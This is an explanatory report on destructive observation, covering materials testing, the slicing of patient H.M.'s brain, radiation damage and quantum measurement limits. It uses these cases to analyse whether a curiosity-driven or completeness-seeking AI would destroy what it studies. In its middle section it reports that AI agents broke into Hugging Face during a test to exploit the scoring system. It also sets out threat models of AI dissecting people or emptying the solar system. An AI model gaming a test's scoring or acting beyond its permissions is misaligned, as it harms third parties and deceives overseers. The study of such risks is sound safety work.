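# Destructive observation: when learning about a system damages or destroys it

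## What destructive observation is

Destructive observation is learning about an object in a way that damages it, takes it apart or uses it up. Engineers do this when they pull a steel bar until it snaps, and anatomists do it when they slice a brain. The subject comes up in AI safety because some people have proposed building an AI whose main goal is to understand things, and such an AI might find that the quickest way to understand something is to destroy it.

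In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy whom hundreds of scientific papers call H.M. He removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Researchers worked with him for more than fifty years and learned a great deal about what he could do. They found, for example, that his intelligence was normal and that he could still learn new motor skills. But Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014), in *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning*, write that nobody could definitively assess the extent of the operation while he lived. The 1993 MRI images, described in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, had a resolution of one millimetre. Imaging of that sort showed that about half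 the hippocampus remained, but could not show whether its neurons were present and healthy.

Molaison had donated his brain to science, and he died in December 2008. *After Death, H.M.'s Brain Uploaded to the Cloud* (Hughes, 2014) recounts that a year later Annese's team froze the brain as a single block and spent 53 hours cutting it up. This produced 2,401 slices, each 0.07 millimetres thick according to Live Science's *Famous Amnesia Patient's Brain Cut into 2,401 Slices*, and the team photographed every one. Under the microscope, the surviving hippocampal tissue still had its distinctive cell structure. The slices also showed widespread damage in the deep white matter and a small lesion in the left orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The procedure harmed nobody, since Molaison was dead and had agreed to it, but it would have killed a living man, which is the feature that matters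 for the rest of this report.

### Three grades of damage

A *perturbing* observation changes the state of the object but leaves it intact. A tyre gauge lets out a little air, and a mercury thermometer absorbs some heat from the body it measures. Attention may perturb the mind in a similar way. In a 1938 lecture collected in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, the physicist Niels Bohr recalled an old saying that if we try to analyse our own emotions, "we hardly possess them any longer". Most perturbations are small enough to ignore, but a large or permanent one is hard to distinguish from damage.

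A *dismantling* observation takes the object apart. The parts may survive in excellent condition. Cutting Molaison's brain, for example, damaged only two of the slices, but the arrangement that had made them a working brain is now preserved only as a record.

A *consuming* observation uses up the thing, or the capacity, that it measures. For example, striking a match to find out whether it lights uses up the match. Quality Magazine, a trade journal for manufacturers, gives the example of a bullet-proof vest, which can only be tested by shooting at it. The shot ruins the vest whether or not the bullet gets through, so the same vest can't be tested again. Minitab's *What are destructive tests?*, a help page for users of statistical software, makes the same point about crash tests, in which each car gives one result.

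The grade depends on the question as much as on the object. A single tensile test, which stretches a metal specimen while recording the force and elongation, can go from perturbing the specimen to consuming it. A worked example in Quality Magazine used a flat strip half an inch wide and 0.045 inches thick, with an instrument attached to measure how far it stretched. At low loads, stress and strain rise in proportion and the metal springs back when the load is removed, so measuring its stiffness does almost no damage. Measuring the yield strength, roughly the stress at which the metal stops springing back, leaves the strip slightly longer. At that point the technicians paused the test and removed the instrument. They then pulled the strip until it broke, because they could not measure its ultimate tensile strength, the greatest stress it can bear, with less damage.

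### What the observer wants to know

How much is lost in a destructive procedure depends on whether the observer wants *knowledge of a kind* or *knowledge of an individual*. Knowledge of a kind applies to all or most members of a class, such as how steel of one grade fails, while knowledge of an individual applies to one particular object. *New organizational principles and 3D cytoarchitectonic maps of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* describes a region at the front of the human brain, using ten brains from a donor programme in Düsseldorf that were each cut into 6,000 to 7,500 slices. The aim was to learn about human brains in general, so ten other donors without neurological disease would probably have served about as well. No other donor could have replaced Molaison, because the question was what a surgeon had done to him.

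An observer who wants to learn about a kind of object can break a few examples and keep the rest, but must assume that the broken ones represent the others. Minitab's version of this assumption is that the parts in a batch are identical enough to count as the same part. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Tension Testing of Metallic Materials* (2003, since replaced) cautions that specimens cut from selected portions of a product "may not totally represent" the whole product or its behavior in service. No such inference is available when the observer wants to know about one particular object, and the test destroys that object.

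Knowing an object's present state also differs from knowing its future behaviour. The slices showed the state of Molaison's brain down to the level of cells, but not what the surviving part of his hippocampus had been doing. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, a study of his speech, notes that the functional status of that tissue "was never determined". The memory researcher Menno Witter told Hughes that it could have played some role in Molaison's thinking, but that he would find it hard to predict which. Scientists learned what they know about Molaison's behaviour by studying him while he was alive, and by the time the slices existed, nobody could test a new idea on him.

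The vest is the reverse case, because the buyer can inspect its weave and thickness but wants to know what it will do when a bullet hits it. So "a complete model" of something can mean a full description of how it is now, or a reliable prediction of what it would do under any conditions. A procedure that provides the first can make it impossible to get the second.

### Whether the damage is necessary

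Sometimes physics requires the disturbance. Bohr argued in the same lecture that atomic objects unavoidably interact with measuring instruments, and that this sets an absolute limit on describing how the objects behave independently of the means of observation. On this view, better instruments cannot remove the limit. He also said that in everyday experience one can sharply separate an object from the means of observing it, and that all of classical physics rests on this separation.

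In other cases destruction is just the easiest method available. In the summer of 1964 a geographer, Donald Currey, was taking core samples from very old bristlecone pines below Wheeler Peak, in what is now Great Basin National Park in Nevada. A core is a thin rod of wood that shows the growth rings, and taking one leaves the tree standing. With the US Forest Service's permission, Currey had one of the trees, known as Prometheus, cut down. The National Park Service's *The Prometheus Story* gives several conflicting accounts of why, none of which involves a law of nature: his boring tool broke off in the trunk, or it was too short, or he did not know how to core so large a tree, or he wanted a full cross-section to see the rings better. The stump had 4,862 rings, which put the tree at about 4,900 years old, older than any other tree then known.

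Many cases are harder to place. Quality Magazine states that the vest test has no nondestructive substitute, but this is a claim about the methods manufacturers have now. A good enough simulation of the fibres might some day replace the bullet. The difference matters in practice because better methods can replace a destructive test that is used only because it is cheap, but not one that physics requires.

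### Basic terms

A *model* of a system is anything that can be used to work out what the system is like or what it will do, such as a wiring diagram, a set of equations or a trained neural network. An agent's model need not be stored separately from the rest of the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) offers a proof that one can extract an approximation of an agent's world from any sufficiently capable policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions), even if the policy is partly random. Capable agents will therefore tend to have models of their surroundings as a means to whatever other goals they pursue. A *completeness objective*, by contrast, is a goal that scores an agent by how much of a system its model captures and places no separate value on the system itself.

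A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. More generally, if an agent gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ to the possible states of a system, its uncertainty in bits is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Eight equally likely wiring patterns make 3 bits of uncertainty. An observation that rules out four of them leaves 2 bits, so the agent has gained 1. A yes-or-no question to which the agent is already 90% sure of the answer is worth only about 0.47 bits on average. The *information gain* of an observation is the expected drop in entropy, averaged over the results the observation might have:

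$$\text{information gain} = H_{\text{before}} - \mathbb{E}\,[H_{\text{after}}].$$

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, rather than recording the value the variable takes by itself. Scoville's operation was an intervention on the hippocampus, although he meant it as a treatment, not as an experiment on memory. Interventions and destruction only partly overlap. Keeping a volunteer awake for one night is an intervention but does little lasting harm. Slicing a dead brain destroys it, but researchers do it to record an arrangement that was already there.

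A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much an agent values later rewards relative to present ones. With a factor $\gamma$, a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. A result that arrives in twenty years keeps about 82% of its value with a factor of 0.99 per year, but only about 12% with a factor of 0.90. The discount factor matters here because gentler ways of observing something often take longer to produce results than rough ones.

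### The argument about AI

In 2023 Elon Musk suggested that a maximally curious AI would be good for humanity because it would find humanity interesting. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a blog post, replied that such an AI might find it more efficient to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. The reasoning behind that reply applies to forests and institutions as well as to people, and it comes down to four premises:

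1. The agent values a complete model of some system.
2. Some of the information that the model needs is available only by destroying the system or parts of it, or is cheapest to get in that way.
3. Nothing else in the agent's goal protects the system.
4. The agent has the power to act.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason to destroy the system and no reason of its own to spare it, except what it could still learn by keeping it.

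Theorists have already defined agents that come close to the first premise. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes "knowledge-seeking agents", whose utility function (the quantity they try to maximise) motivates them to learn about their environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two versions. One maximises entropy and does badly in a random environment, because noise distracts it from working out which environment it is in. The other maximises expected information gain. Both can devote themselves to exploration because they don't have to balance it against using what they already know. In this pure form they also satisfy the third premise, since their utility function contains nothing except knowledge. These agents are mathematical constructions, and they are not evidence that any company's AI has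 such a goal.

The formal condition under which a completeness objective favours taking the object apart tests premise 1 by showing how much the premise commits an agent to. Premise 2 is mostly factual and needs the most evidence. In its stronger form, destruction is the only way to learn something, and in its weaker form, destruction is just the way that takes the fewest resources. The physics of measurement bears on the stronger form, while gentler methods, and the value of waiting for them, challenge the weaker one. Destructive testing in industry, the slicing of brains, questions that watching cannot answer, and one-of-a-kind ecosystems and institutions all bear on how often either form holds. Evidence on how well people's records predict them, and on what those records leave undetermined, also tests premise 2, since an agent that can learn enough from records has less to gain by breaking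 anything. The dispute over curious AI depends on premise 3, because Musk's hope is in effect that interest in a thing would be enough to protect it. Changing an agent's objective would address premises 1 and 3, and limiting what it can do would address premise 4.

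## Why an objective that rewards complete models favours destruction

Whether an agent that values a complete model of something gains by destroying it depends on how much the agent can still learn by watching and how long it is willing to wait to learn the rest. It also depends on what the agent's goal counts as knowledge, because "a complete model" can describe several quite different goals.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

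Most theories of learning agents assume a reward that comes from outside the agent, like the score in a video game. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that when such an agent explores, it gives up rewards it could have had immediately and may fall into traps from which it cannot recover. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau defined the first knowledge-seeking agent by removing the outside reward.

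The definition starts from a list of hypotheses about how the environment works. The agent gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a probability $w(\nu)$, and each hypothesis gives each possible observation $e$ a probability $\nu(e)$. The agent's own forecast is the weighted average

$$\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e).$$

An *entropy-seeking* agent values an observation by how improbable it was, so its utility is $-\log_2 \xi(e)$. On average this comes to $\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)$, the entropy of the forecast in bits. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, defined an *information-seeking* agent instead. It values an observation by the information gained about which hypothesis is true. *AIXIjs* derives the expected value of this gain as

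$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The fraction compares one hypothesis's forecast with the agent's overall forecast. If all the hypotheses predict the same thing, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the observation is worth nothing.

A standard identity connects the two agents:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)=\text{expected information gain}+\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu).$$

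The last term is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. Suppose both agents are certain that a coin is fair. Every toss is worth 1 bit to the entropy-seeker and nothing to the information-seeker. A second coin has either two heads or two tails, and both agents think these equally likely. Its first toss is worth 1 bit to both agents, and later tosses are worth nothing. So the entropy-seeker tosses the second coin at most once and otherwise keeps tossing the fair one, from which it learns nothing about how the world works.

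Orseau accepted this criticism of his first agent. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that the agent might stare at a detuned television for ever. In the *AIXIjs* simulations, two variants of the entropy-seeker likewise stayed with a source of noise and did not explore, while the information-seeker explored normally. In environments without randomness, the last term of the identity is zero, so the entropy-seeker and the information-seeker have the same objective. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that the performance of both agents approaches the best possible in such environments.

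An agent that can tamper with its own inputs can give itself any reward it likes, and Ring and Orseau studied several kinds of agent with this power. Orseau argues in the MIRI interview that an agent cannot fake knowledge this way, because it already knows whatever it would feed itself. This is an advantage of seeking knowledge over seeking rewards, but it can be bad for the objects the agent studies. A knowledge-seeker still has to get its information from the real forest or brain, whereas a reward-seeker that has taken over its own inputs no longer needs to examine either.

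Orseau and colleagues also prove that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. This result covers only those irreversible acts that would end the agent's own learning. An agent that takes one object apart still has the rest of the world to study, and it gains whatever information the object contained.

### When dismantling pays

A small model shows how the choice works. It is an illustration constructed for this purpose, with no source in the literature, and it is much simpler than the agents above. An agent studies one object over periods $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ In each period it can watch the object, which yields $r_t$ bits and does no harm, or dismantle it, which yields $H$ bits and ends the object. The agent discounts later bits by a factor $\gamma$ per period and cares about nothing else. If it dismantles in period $T$, its total is

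$$V(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T H.$$

Consider an agent in period $T$ that could put off dismantling by one period. It would gain $r_T$ bits from watching, but the $H$ bits would arrive a period later and be worth only $\gamma H$. Waiting is therefore better when $r_T+\gamma H > H$, which is the same as

$$r_T > (1-\gamma)H.$$

If $r_t$ falls over time, the best time to dismantle the object is the first period in which $r_t$ is below $(1-\gamma)H$. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ values $H$ bits now as much as 1% of $H$ in every period forever, so the object is worth keeping only while it yields at least that much per period.

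Let $H$ be 1,000 bits, and let $r_t$ start at 100 bits and halve every 10 periods. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 10 bits. Watching yields 10.15 bits in period 33 and 9.47 in period 34, so the agent dismantles the object in period 34. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the threshold is 1 bit, and the agent waits until period 67. The discount rate is a tenth as high, but the agent waits only about twice as long. Because the yield from watching falls exponentially, each tenfold cut in the threshold delays dismantling by only about 33 periods.

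The incentive to dismantle the system eventually is strong. With $\gamma = 0.99$, dismantling at once scores 1,000 discounted bits and watching for ever scores about 1,311. The best score, about 1,933, comes from watching until period 34 and then dismantling. Waiting until period 50 loses only about 2% of that score, but never dismantling loses about a third.

The object survives permanently if $r_t$ never falls below the threshold. For example, the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would never dismantle the object if the yield of watching levelled off at 12 bits.

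Without discounting, the threshold is zero. If there is also a fixed end date, each period of watching adds something without any loss, so the agent dismantles the object last. Leike and Hutter define both of their knowledge-seeking agents this way, as maximising what they receive up to the end of a finite lifetime. They also allow the lifetime to depend on the current time step. If the end always lies 100 steps ahead, the agent always plans to dismantle the object in 100 steps and never does, so the object survives only because the agent's planning is inconsistent.

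The researchers who studied Henry Molaison also observed him for as long as they could before slicing his brain. When they could slice it depended on his death and his consent, which the model does not include.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that watching and dismantling reveal different things. If dismantling would also reveal everything the agent could learn by watching, then watching adds nothing to the total and only delays it, so an agent that discounts at all dismantles in period 0. A partial overlap can instead delay destruction. If half of what watching reveals overlaps in this way, the best time to dismantle in the example moves from period 34 to period 41, because watching has by then already revealed much of what dismantling would have shown, leaving only about 297 of the original 1,000 bits.

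The other assumptions are easier to deal with. The figures below all take $\gamma = 0.99$ and change one thing at a time.

- *The object lasts until the agent ends it.* If it has a 1% chance of being lost in each period, the threshold rises to 19.9 bits and the agent dismantles in period 24. Fragile things go sooner. The exception is an object that the agent can still take apart after its natural end, as Annese's team did with Molaison's brain.
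- *The agent has nothing else to study.* If it could be learning 30 bits per period elsewhere once it has finished with this object, the threshold rises to 40 bits and the date moves up to period 14.
- *Dismantling costs nothing.* A cost equal to 500 bits, from resistance for example, halves the net yield but delays dismantling only to period 44. A cost above 1,000 bits would prevent it.
- *Watching becomes steadily less informative.* Imagine an insect that yields 5 bits per period while it lies dormant for ten periods, then 30 bits per period for the next ten. An agent that dismantles as soon as the yield is below 10 bits does so immediately and scores 1,000. Waiting for twenty periods would have scored about 1,125, so the agent has to look further ahead than one period.
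- *What dismantling yields stays the same.* If better instruments raised it by slightly more than 1% per period, waiting would always pay. Better instruments might also make dismantling unnecessary, which gives waiting a further value.
- *There is only one such object.* If there are many like it, the agent can take a few apart and watch the others.
- *The object has no value apart from information.* If the agent valued the object's existence at the equivalent of 10 bits per period, it would never dismantle it, however little there was left to see.

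A large $H$ matters more than any of these changes except the last. If dismantling yielded 20,000 bits instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 200 bits. Watching yields less than that even at the start, so the agent would not watch at all. Objects with a lot of fine internal structure that is not visible from outside are therefore the most at risk of being dismantled.

### What counts as a complete model

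A completeness objective rewards an agent for capturing more of a system, but "more" can refer to different things.

A complete model could mean a model of the object's present state, or how its parts are arranged on a given date. Dismantling the object would probably reveal everything about that arrangement that watching could, and faster, at least if the agent can keep track of the parts. This goal fits the prediction in the Astral Codex Ten post that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, destroy the originals as unnecessary and inconvenient, and run simulations from the scans. A goal of always knowing the current state also favours preserved specimens, which stay as they were, over living things, which keep changing and have to be measured again.

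An agent that wants the *laws of behaviour*, meaning what the object would do under any conditions, has more reason to preserve it. The information-seeking agent is close to this type. Orseau and colleagues show that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. But its total expected information gain cannot exceed the uncertainty it started with, since entropy cannot fall below zero. If it starts with 5,000 bits of uncertainty about the laws, watching can yield an expected 10 bits per period for at most 500 periods. The expected yield eventually drops below any fixed threshold. If dismantling the object can still add information at that point, the agent dismantles it. If not, the agent has no reason either to destroy the object or to keep it.

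*Future history*, meaning everything that will ever happen to the object, does not run out in the same way. A city or a forest produces new events every day, so watching could stay above the threshold forever. But for an agent that wants to record history, the result of a fair coin toss is as good a fact as any other. Such an agent is an entropy-seeker, and recording noise serves its goal. The object's safety therefore depends on whether something noisier could take its place. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that, if curiosity follows a formal measure of complexity, an AI might eventually replace humans with random noise, which is more complex by that measure. In the terms of the model, the agent can learn more elsewhere, which raises the threshold.

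A small change in the goal makes the problem worse. If the agent is scored on how accurately it predicts history, rather than on how much information it gains, it benefits from making the future easier to predict. Orseau said in the MIRI interview that an agent that only wanted to predict all possible futures might jump into a trap where its observations would be the same whatever it did, because its predictions would then be perfect. He added that a proper knowledge-seeker would give no value to such a move. A dead animal is easier to predict than a live one, so killing it improves the predicting agent's score even if the agent learns nothing from the body.

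The last reading is the *share of facts known*. An agent can raise this share by learning more or by reducing what there is to know. Suppose a world contains two objects with 1,000 facts about each, and the agent knows 900 facts about one and 100 about the other. It knows 50% of the total. If it destroys the second object without examining it, and the lost facts no longer count, it knows 90% of what remains. An agent that dismantles things to gain bits at least examines them first, but this one gains most by destroying whatever it understands least. Astral Codex Ten gives the extreme case of an AI that wants to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. If the AI empties the solar system, it can be confident that it knows every fact about it. The post also describes an AI that is curious only about things that already exist, and that bans people from having children because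 new people would make the world more complicated.

The goal of learning an object's laws of behaviour protects the object most at the start, and the goal of learning its future history protects it most in the long run. But neither gives the agent a reason to keep this particular object once it has learned the laws or found a richer source of events. Musk's hope that humans would stay interesting to a curious AI depends on a goal like learning future history.

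### Knowledge as an end and as a means

So far the agent has sought knowledge for its own sake. Psychologists call a motive *intrinsic* if a person does something for its own satisfactions rather than for a separate result. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to artificial agents and treats knowledge-seeking as one of several intrinsic goals that a designer could build into the same agent design. An agent with this goal has no natural reason to stop exploring until it is certain. In one simulation in *AIXIjs*, an information-seeker in a small maze was still exploring at step 200, long after it had visited every square it could reach, because it was not quite sure how the squares behaved. Certainty may also be impossible. The thesis gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next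 Tuesday, which no observation before then can rule out.

Most agents that learn would do so to achieve some other goal. They can decide what to investigate by estimating the *value of information*, which is how much better they expect to do at that goal if they find something out. If an agent will receive 100 points for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and is already 90% sure of the answer, learning it is worth 10 points. If the agent would act the same way whatever it found, the information is worth nothing, however many bits it contains.

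*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an article in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would most likely seek information because it had calculated that the information would be useful. According to the article, an AI that already makes this calculation has no reason to add a drive to find things out for their own sake, and one that starts with such a drive might replace it with the calculation. The article concedes that large language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did. If the article is right about the typical case, a completeness objective would have to come from a designer's choice or an accident of training.

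In the model, an agent that wants all the bits loses far more by sparing the object than an agent that needs only some of them. Suppose an agent needs only 300 bits, and any 300 will do. It scores 300 if it dismantles the object at once and gets them all in period 0, and about 297 if it watches and has them by period 3. The difference is only about 3 bits, so almost any inconvenience in dismantling would make watching the better choice. An agent with the same discount factor that wanted everything would lose more than 600 bits by never dismantling the object.

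But if the needed fact is inside the object, an agent that seeks knowledge as a means can be more dangerous in the short run than one that seeks it as an end. It has no use for what 34 periods of watching would have taught it, so it dismantles the object immediately. An agent may also still destroy things after it has stopped investigating. If Anyone Builds It describes a hypothetical AI that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake. It uses up a galaxy trying different kinds, stops when further improvements become negligible, and turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it found.

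In a recent case of knowledge sought as a means to an end, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the break-in was part of the agents' research into how to exploit the test's scoring system.

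Whether such an agent ever stops exploring also depends on what its designers require of it. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, which pursues rewards but switches to seeking information whenever it expects to gain more than a threshold amount. With a fixed threshold and a finite amount to learn, it would eventually stop switching. But the designers wanted to guarantee that its average performance would approach the best possible in any computable environment, so they made the threshold shrink towards zero. As a result, BayesExp explores more and more rarely but never stops entirely.

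Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that, under an assumption about the environment, an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance ends up destroyed or incapacitated. This happens because the agent can rule out a better way of acting only by trying it, and some of the things it tries are irreversible. An agent that explores this thoroughly could also do irreversible damage to its surroundings, even though it has no interest in knowledge for its own sake.

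## How measurement does damage, and whether physics requires it

A knowledge-seeking agent would want to dismantle an object only if doing so revealed a lot that gentler observation would miss. How much gentler observation misses depends partly on physics and partly on the available instruments. Every measurement begins with an interaction, as *Quantum Measurements* (2014), a guide for experimental physicists, points out. But an interaction need not do any real harm. A thermometer can measure a tree's temperature without damaging it as an axe would.

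### Contact, cutting and chemistry

An instrument that touches an object pushes on it or exchanges heat with it, and either can damage the object. Engineers can usually reduce the damage by building a more sensitive instrument, which needs a smaller push. The exception is a test of how much force the object can withstand, such as finding the load that breaks a steel strip.

Electron microscopes can show very fine detail, but electrons penetrate at most a few hundred nanometres of tissue (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so anatomists have to slice or mill the tissue to see inside it. X-rays pass through millimetres or centimetres of tissue, which can make cutting unnecessary.

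Chemical preparation distinguishes structures that would otherwise look alike. Soft tissue barely stands out in an X-ray image, so for *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* (2025), Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues stained mouse brain tissue with osmium, a heavy metal, and set it in a resin developed for the nuclear and aerospace industries. They then cut pillars 10 to 30 micrometres wide and cooled them to below −178 °C. "Nondestructive" fairly describes the effect on the stained block, because electron microscopy afterwards showed its membranes intact, but the mouse was killed to obtain the tissue.

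### Why finer detail costs more radiation

X-rays and electrons do damage by depositing energy. The dose is measured in grays, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. According to PNNL's *Health Impacts from Acute Radiation Exposure* (2003), a report from a US government laboratory, a dose of about 4.5 grays kills half of people within 60 days if they get minimal medical care.

Fine detail needs a large dose because an image is a count of particles, and small counts are noisy. Suppose a beam delivers $N$ X-rays per unit area to a feature of width $d$. About $Nd^2$ of them cross the feature, with random variation of about $\sqrt{Nd^2}$. If the feature changes the count by a fraction $C$, the signal is $CNd^2$. A common rule of thumb, the Rose criterion, requires the signal to be five times the noise:

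$$\frac{CNd^2}{\sqrt{Nd^2}}\ge 5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge\frac{25}{C^2d^2}.$$

A thinner feature also affects the beam less, and $C$ is roughly proportional to $d$. The required $N$ and the dose therefore rise as $1/d^4$, so halving the feature size multiplies the dose by 16.

Howells, Beetz and colleagues, in *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage*, checked this rule for X-ray diffraction microscopy, which reconstructs an image from the pattern of X-rays that a sample scatters. Their measurements on freeze-dried yeast fitted the fourth power well, although some other data gave a power as low as 3.1. A three-dimensional image needs no higher a dose than a flat one of the same resolution and reliability, because the dose can be divided among many faint views from different angles.

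They also collected evidence on how much radiation frozen biological samples can take. The finest structure goes first. When they exposed a crystal of ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) to X-rays for about 24 hours, the spots in the diffraction pattern that carried the finest detail faded before the others. Across many experiments, the tolerable dose was about 100 million grays for each nanometre of resolution. The two lines cross at around 10 nanometres, which gives these rounded figures for a protein feature in frozen water:

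| Feature size | Dose needed (grays) | Dose tolerated (grays) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | 60 million | 2 billion |
| 10 nm | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 5 nm | 16 billion | 500 million |

Imaging at 5 nanometres requires 32 times the dose that the sample can tolerate. Egerton and Nave (2026), in *Damage-limited resolution for X-ray and electron microscopy of organic specimens*, support the earlier estimate. They also find a typical limit of about 10 nanometres for single features, though the limit is 1.4 nanometres in their best case, electrons passing through an extremely thin sample. They add that the optics of most X-ray microscopes still can't reach the resolution that damage would allow.

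Better software can reduce the required dose much more than it reduces the size of the smallest visible feature. Egerton and Nave report that denoising algorithms can cut the required signal-to-noise ratio by as much as a factor of 5, which would cut the dose by a factor of 25. But the needed dose rises as $1/d^4$ while the tolerated dose is proportional to $d$, so the smallest visible feature shrinks only by a factor of the fifth root of 25, or about 1.9. These algorithms also rely partly on prior knowledge of what such samples look like, so they help least with whatever is unusual about a particular sample.

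Having many copies helps far more. A crystal contains so many identical molecules that each can receive about 100 million times less than the dose needed to image one alone. Researchers can therefore map a protein atom by atom even though a single molecule would not survive the exposure. The map describes that type of protein rather than any particular molecule. This approach can't map the connections in one person's brain, because there are no copies across which to spread the dose.

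### Recording a molecule before it flies apart

In 1970 Breedlove and Trammel argued that scattered radiation could never show the individual atoms of a molecule, because the necessary dose would destroy it. *XFELs for structure and dynamics in biology* notes that the pair allowed a possible exception for neutrons and helium atoms. X-rays are at a particular disadvantage because, as Chapman, Caleman and Timneanu calculate in *Diffraction before destruction* (2014), carbon absorbs about 30 of them for every one it scatters usefully. The absorbed X-rays knock electrons out of atoms, and the ratio can be altered only by changing the wavelength.

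The argument assumes that the damage happens while the image is forming. *Opportunities and challenges for time-resolved studies of protein structural dynamics* describes simulations from 2000 that suggested a short enough pulse could end before the atoms moved. X-ray free-electron lasers now produce pulses that last tens of femtoseconds or less (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). To blur a detail of 0.1 nanometres during a 10-femtosecond pulse, an atom would have to move at 10 kilometres per second.

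Slow exposures of frozen protein crystals can deliver doses of up to about 30 million grays, whereas the laser experiments have exceeded a billion, enough to heat the sample to as much as 200,000 °C. The scattered X-rays leave the crystal before it vaporises. Each crystal gives only one pattern, from an unknown angle, so researchers stream crystals through a beam that fires up to 120 pulses per second and merge tens of thousands of patterns into one structure.

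Recent tests mostly support the assumption that the record shows an undamaged molecule. Williams, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Damage before destruction?*, varied the pulse length from 8 to 53 femtoseconds and found no significant shift in atomic positions in two radiation-sensitive proteins, although they saw signs of lost electrons. Galchenkova, Dawod and colleagues (2026), in *Radiation damage in serial femtosecond crystallography studied in hemoglobin*, could not distinguish structures recorded with 3- and 10-femtosecond pulses. They caution that researchers still don't fully understand how much damage occurs in such experiments.

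The method preserves the data but destroys the object. *Open data set of live cyanobacterial cells imaged using an X-ray laser* documents an experiment in which the bacteria were alive when the pulse reached them. Slower X-ray methods would have killed them long before delivering enough dose for a sharp image. An agent that valued only the record would count this as an improvement, but the method has a serious drawback for a one-of-a-kind object, which can be imaged from only one view before it is destroyed.

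### Quantum limits

Radiation damage depends on the choice of probe, but quantum mechanics sets limits that apply to every probe. *Back-action* is the disturbance a measurement causes in the system being measured. For example, fixing a particle's position to within $\Delta x$ leaves its momentum uncertain by at least $\hbar/(2\Delta x)$, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$.

A short calculation gives two more general limits. Any two quantum states have an *overlap*, $\langle\psi|\phi\rangle$. It is 0 if some measurement can always tell them apart and 1 if they are identical, and an isolated system's evolution never changes it. Suppose that an instrument examines an object in state $\psi$ or $\phi$, leaves it exactly as it was, and ends up in a state $a_\psi$ or $a_\phi$ that records which it was. Then

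$$\langle\psi|\phi\rangle=\langle\psi|\phi\rangle\,\langle a_\psi|a_\phi\rangle .$$

If the overlap is not zero, we can divide by it to get $\langle a_\psi|a_\phi\rangle=1$. The instrument then ends in the same state either way and has recorded nothing. Any measurement that helps to distinguish partly overlapping states must therefore disturb at least one of them.

By the *no-cloning theorem*, no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, so an observer can't protect the original by measuring a copy instead. A machine that perfectly copied two states $\psi$ and $\phi$ would change their overlap from $x=\langle\psi|\phi\rangle$ to $x^2$. Quantum evolution preserves overlaps, so $x=x^2$, which is true only for 0 and 1. A machine can still copy states that are perfectly distinguishable ($x=0$), which is why computers can copy files.

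The *gentle measurement lemma* puts a ceiling on the disturbance. In the version given in *Communication over Quantum Channels with Parameter Estimation* (2020), if a system in state $\rho$ gives a certain result with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, then an ideal measurement that gives this result leaves a state $\rho'$ with

$$\lVert\rho-\rho'\rVert_1\le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The left-hand side is a distance, from 0 for identical states to 2 for perfectly distinguishable ones. The state moves by at most 0.2 if the result was 99% certain, and by at most 0.002 if it was 99.9999% certain.

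A gentle measurement can still be informative, because the lemma concerns how reliably the object's state determines the result, and the observer may not know that state. For example, a coin under a cup is already either heads or tails, and looking at it gives the observer a full bit of information while hardly disturbing the coin. *Gentle Measurement of Quantum States and Differential Privacy* (2019) likewise distinguishes gentle measurements from "weak" ones, which typically return very little information.

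### Testing a bomb without setting it off

In *Quantum Mechanical Interaction-Free Measurements*, published in 1993, the physicists Avshalom Elitzur and Lev Vaidman described a test that seems to get information about an object without damaging it. They imagined a stock of bombs, some of them duds. A working bomb explodes if a single photon (a particle of light) touches its trigger, while a dud lets the photon through. Without quantum mechanics, the only way to confirm that a bomb works is to set it off.

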